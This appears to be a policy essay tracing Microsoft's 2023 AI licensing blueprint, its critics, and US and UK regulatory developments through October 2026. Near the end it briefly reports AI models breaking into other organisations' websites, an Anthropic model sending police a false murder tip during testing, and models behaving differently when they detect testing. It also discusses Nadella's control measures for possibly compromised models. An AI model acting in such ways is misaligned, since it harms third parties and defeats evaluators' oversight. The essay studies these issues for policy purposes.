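The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by October. That month, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare. He had argued this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release a model.

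Conner is right about the pressure on companies, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But a licence normally gives permission in advance and on known terms, and Fable was already on sale when Commerce acted. Partly for that reason, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome "the worst version" of licensing.

| | Smith's design | US practice in 2026 |
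|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New law and a new regulator | Voluntary framework, with export controls used once |
| Which models | Compute at first, then capability | NSA decision based on classified cyber tests |
| Notice of training | Required for large runs | Optional talks about models under development |
| Risk assessment | Any dangerous or breakthrough capability | Cyber capabilities |
| Testing before release | Internal and external experts | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
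| Checkpoints | Several | None in the order |
| Controlled deployment | According to assessed risk | Selected partners first, for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Monitoring afterwards | Required | Anthropic's promise to report serious bypasses |
| Datacentres | Licence required | No licence |
| Customer checks | For sensitive uses | By nationality, for Anthropic in June |

The government has adopted the capability threshold that Smith preferred, but only for hacking. A model would not meet it merely because it could help someone design a pathogen. Customer checks may spread separately, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

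The missing datacentre licence matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The August framework leaves these models out, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Smith's scheme could have kept an unlicensed open model out of American commercial datacentres, wherever its developer had trained it, but not off servers abroad.

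## How was the blueprint received, and has Microsoft held to it?

In 2023 the leading AI companies agreed that governments should regulate the most powerful models, but they disagreed about who should do it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three days before the blueprint, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, which Smith did not propose. Like him, they did not want to require licences for less capable models.

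In June 2023 comments to the US Commerce Department, Google opposed creating a "Department of AI" and supported a "hub-and-spoke" approach instead. NIST would be the hub, advising the agencies that already regulate banks, hospitals and other industries. Google argued that AI raises different problems in each industry and that existing regulators understand them best.

Smith and Google agreed about regulating applications but differed over regulating the general-purpose model underneath, before anyone has built a product with it. A banking regulator can judge lending software, but neither it nor any other sector's regulator has a particular reason to test whether a model can break into computers. Google's plan therefore left a gap, which became a practical problem in 2026, when US officials wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and resorted to export controls.

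Other critics objected to licensing itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded within days in *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control* (2023). He saw the licences and customer checks as a step towards government control of computing, and he expected open-source developers to suffer. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a government-approved cartel that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

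### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. Suppose testing, lawyers and security cost $10 million per model. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the licence would add less than a tenth to OpenAI's costs for that model. A start-up that had planned to spend $5 million on its model would go out of business if it had to pay the same $10 million.

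Smith answers that the start-up wouldn't need a licence. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Smith (2023) says most AI models do discrete tasks, such as translating text, and need no new legislation. A company that builds an application on someone else's model would not need a model licence either. This is a good answer for most start-ups, but the few that hope to compete directly with OpenAI would still face the cost.

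In the scholarly paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues also argued for regulating this small group of models. They reasoned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly to other people. The paper recommends safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. It also warns that regulation could slow innovation or fall under the influence of the companies it covers. Its authors included academics, staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Their affiliations don't invalidate the argument, but they mean the paper is not independent evidence that the industry's proposals were disinterested.

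Smith had a much weaker answer for open models, whose developers give up the control that the blueprint's duties require. In September he told senators that they needed to think deeply about the effect on open-source models, and that an innovative open-source ecosystem was important. Microsoft had by then started offering Meta's open Llama 2 model on Azure, so it had a commercial reason to care. But he suggested neither an exemption nor alternative duties, so Thierer's objection still holds for open models.

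### Would Microsoft profit?

Microsoft sells computing from the kind of datacentre that the blueprint would license, so it stood to gain customers from the licensing rule. The blueprint responds that others could qualify and that nobody would need a hyperscale cloud, one of the giant networks of datacentres that Microsoft and a few competitors run.

This reply shows that Microsoft was not asking for a monopoly, but not that the market would stay as open as before. Microsoft already employs large security and compliance teams and can spread their cost over many customers. A utility that builds one datacentre has to pay for all of its security and compliance itself, and may well rent from Microsoft instead.

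Microsoft would also have taken on the duties of a licensed operator. Smith never specified the requirements or the penalties, so it is hard to say whether those duties would have cost the company more than it gained. The objection is a reason for governments to keep Microsoft from writing the licence conditions, but it doesn't show whether a datacentre licence would make people safer.

### Could licensing work at all?

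Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Licensing is meant to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. But the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls quickly, so more and more people can afford it. Regulators would have to find and control all of them, in every country. Licensing would also concentrate the market in a few companies, and a flaw in one popular model could then affect thousands of products at once. They preferred to strengthen what attackers would target, for example by improving computer security.

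Critics of the blueprint's licensing proposal were right about how models spread. Chinese developers now publish the weights of models only some months behind the best American ones, and American licensing cannot undo their release.

Their argument also exposes a choice that Smith avoided. He wanted to license only a few frontier models and to define them by what they can do, but these aims conflict over time. If the regulator keeps the capability threshold where it is, falling costs will extend the licensing requirement to small companies and eventually university laboratories. If it raises the threshold so that only a few models need licences, it stops controlling abilities that it considered dangerous a year or two earlier.

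Even so, a licence that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can be worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remedy takes time, because defenders have to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in cyber defence for a similar reason. A licence could require such a head start, which now depends on the developer's judgement and pressure from officials. This is more modest than Smith's aim of keeping AI under control, and a regulator would have to show that each delay was long enough to help.

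### Europe and the Senate in 2023

Smith took the blueprint to Brussels on 29 June 2023. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, so he compared each of his five points with the draft, and he kept all five. He wanted the voluntary G7 code to cover safety brakes, licences for highly capable models and duties for datacentres, but he did not ask for a new EU agency.

He also raised the possibility of new international regulators for high-risk systems, modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization. An aircraft certified in one country can land in another without a refit, and he wanted the same mutual recognition for AI systems that one government had found safe.

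The European version differs from the American one in two details. Smith noted that the AI Act did not expressly require know-your-customer checks, but argued that companies would need them anyway to meet the Act's obligations. He also suggested that European authorities, when buying high-risk AI, could require suppliers to prove their compliance through third-party audits, whereas in Washington he had proposed that suppliers attest to it themselves. He did not explain why European buyers should get the stronger check.

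Microsoft also published editions for other countries. OnMSFT, a news site about the company, mentions one for India in August, and the Japanese edition followed later in the year.

On 12 September, Smith testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had just released the outline of an AI law. Under their plan, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, and it could audit applicants. The senators also wanted to make companies liable for harm and to deny AI the protection of Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

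Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing system. The senators' system went further than his May proposal because it would have required licenses for some uses of AI as well as for the most capable models. He also agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 with rules better suited to AI.

In his testimony, Smith answered some questions that the blueprint had left open. Developers would build the safety brakes, and the companies using the AI would have to prove that they could operate them. Those companies would also be responsible for labelling AI-generated images and video where deception could do serious harm. But Smith now suggested that regulators focus at first on "highly capable" systems when deciding which infrastructure AI needed brakes. That might leave out a simple program that balances a power grid, even though it could cause the same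 blackout as a more capable system.

In September, Microsoft repeated all its main requests from May: the brakes, both kinds of licence, the customer checks and a dedicated regulator. Smith hedged the details more, saying for instance that a licensing system "may require" advance notice of large training runs. Congress never passed the framework, and Smith has not since endorsed a licensing plan as specific.

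### A change of emphasis, 2024 to July 2026

On 1 November 2024, the company published *AI for startups*, a joint statement by Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Smith, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. Smith was now arguing alongside Andreessen, who had accused AI executives of wanting a cartel. The statement asked for laws that focus on people who misuse AI and that avoid new barriers for young companies. That is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's licensing proposal, which would require developers to get permission before any misuse has occurred. But the statement did not withdraw the blueprint, and a licence limited to a few very expensive models would not directly restrict most start-ups.

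Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. His prepared testimony, *Winning the AI race*, focused on electricity, skilled workers, research and the export of American technology. He did not ask for model licences or a new agency. He wanted to keep security standards for foreign datacentres that receive advanced American chips, but remove the Biden administration's numerical caps on exports. Those standards most closely resemble the 2023 proposal for licensed datacentres, although as an export condition they apply only abroad and protect chips more than they control models.

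Senators had asked him about a different subject, so the omission does not show a reversal. But he could have told a committee in charge of technology policy that licensing remained urgent, and he chose other priorities.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Smith said AI companies don't need laws to do the right thing on matters such as child safety and the future of work, according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. He was talking about what companies should do while governments debate legislation. His keynote there addressed a different subject, the risk that AI will widen the economic gap between rich and poor countries, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026).

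The remark doesn't contradict any of the five points, because none of them proposed a law on child safety or employment, but it fits badly with his 2023 argument that accountability requires law. He had also asked Congress to protect children's needs by making sure AI complied with existing law. Without a statute, a company may still know what is right, but outsiders have little recourse if it acts otherwise.

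By July Smith was again asking for rules. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. He told Nolan that the US now had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan under it. He thought officials were right to act on an urgent security risk but had no tool except an export control. He also said that frontier models need assessment before release, which had been part of the licence proposed in 2023.

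Smith said officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market for everyone, and used the export control only when Anthropic refused. Politicians abroad commonly saw the control as an attempt to cut off foreigners. Microsoft had its own reasons to calm foreign governments. Smith admitted that customers abroad won't buy American services unless they are confident that the supply will continue.

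His remedy was vague, however. He said the government should avoid being "heavy-handed" but have "enough of a touch" to do what was necessary. He did not say whether this meant requiring a licence.

### The proposals of October 2026

Nadella and Smith both called for emergency brakes within two days of each other in October 2026, but they addressed different audiences. Nadella wrote for companies that use AI. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes his long post on X of 10 October, in which he said companies should assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and contain it from the start. He also said an authorised person should always be able to pause or stop a model in the middle of a task.

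The brake was one of seven principles. Nadella also wanted companies to:

- avoid relying on a single model for an important outcome, or letting a model check its own work;
- keep tamper-proof records of a model's actions that people can read;
- test whole systems continuously, including against attacks;
- decide for themselves what a model may access and do;
- arrange audits that don't depend on the model under review; and
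- tell the people affected when a system fails or someone compromises it.

Nadella's design improves on the 2023 safety brake in one important way, because it puts the controls outside the model and does not rely on the model to detect its own faults. He calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but says it is not enough, since nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026) quotes his summary that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

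The advice also suits Microsoft's business. To follow it, a customer would need identity checks, activity logs and access to models from several developers, all of which Microsoft sells. Nadella's principles are voluntary, so his post does not renew the 2023 request for a legal duty.

Smith did call for legislation. In a BBC podcast released on 11 October, he said that washing machines had to meet more safety rules than AI, and that voluntary pledges were no longer enough. Constantin (2026) sets out Smith's three measures in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*.

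The first was a safety brake on any AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. The companies running the models would have one brake, and the cloud would have another. Smith kept the two-layer design of 2023 and extended it to devices, which could presumably include robots and vehicles.

His second measure, which was new, would legally require incident reports when an AI agent broke into someone's systems, so that the victims found out, as they do after a data breach. In 2023 he had wanted licensed developers to share safety information with their regulator, but had not proposed a duty to tell victims. The change followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' websites. During testing, an Anthropic model had also sent police a false tip about a murder. A duty limited to break-ins would not cover that case, although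 a false accusation could do more harm than many intrusions.

Smith called the third measure, on whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release, the most important. A compulsory sign-off would restore the central part of the 2023 licence, because a developer could not release a model without official permission. It would also go further than the assessment he mentioned in July, which a developer might be free to ignore.

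He compared this with inspecting milk and certifying passenger aircraft. Milk inspectors measure known contaminants against agreed limits, but AI evaluators have no comparable limit for how good a model may be at hacking or deception. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a pass before the sign-off could mean much.

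Smith wanted the UK to lead because he thinks its AI Security Institute is the best in the world at testing models. Relying on existing institutes would be quicker than creating the agency Smith requested in 2023. But if a British evaluator refused to approve a model, that would not by itself stop an American company from releasing it in the US. Other countries would have to give the evaluator's decision legal force, perhaps through the kind of mutual recognition Smith recommended in Brussels.

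Two days after the podcast came out, on the eve of an AI summit in Dublin, Smith told reporters that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). The three measures, as Constantin reports them, do not include datacentre licences, customer checks or advance notice of training runs, though Smith has not publicly renounced any of these. No post title up to 27 October in *Responsible AI*, an index on Microsoft's blog, announces the new proposals. The interview leaves out much of what a legislator would need, such as who could overrule the evaluators and what would happen to a company that released a model without their approval.
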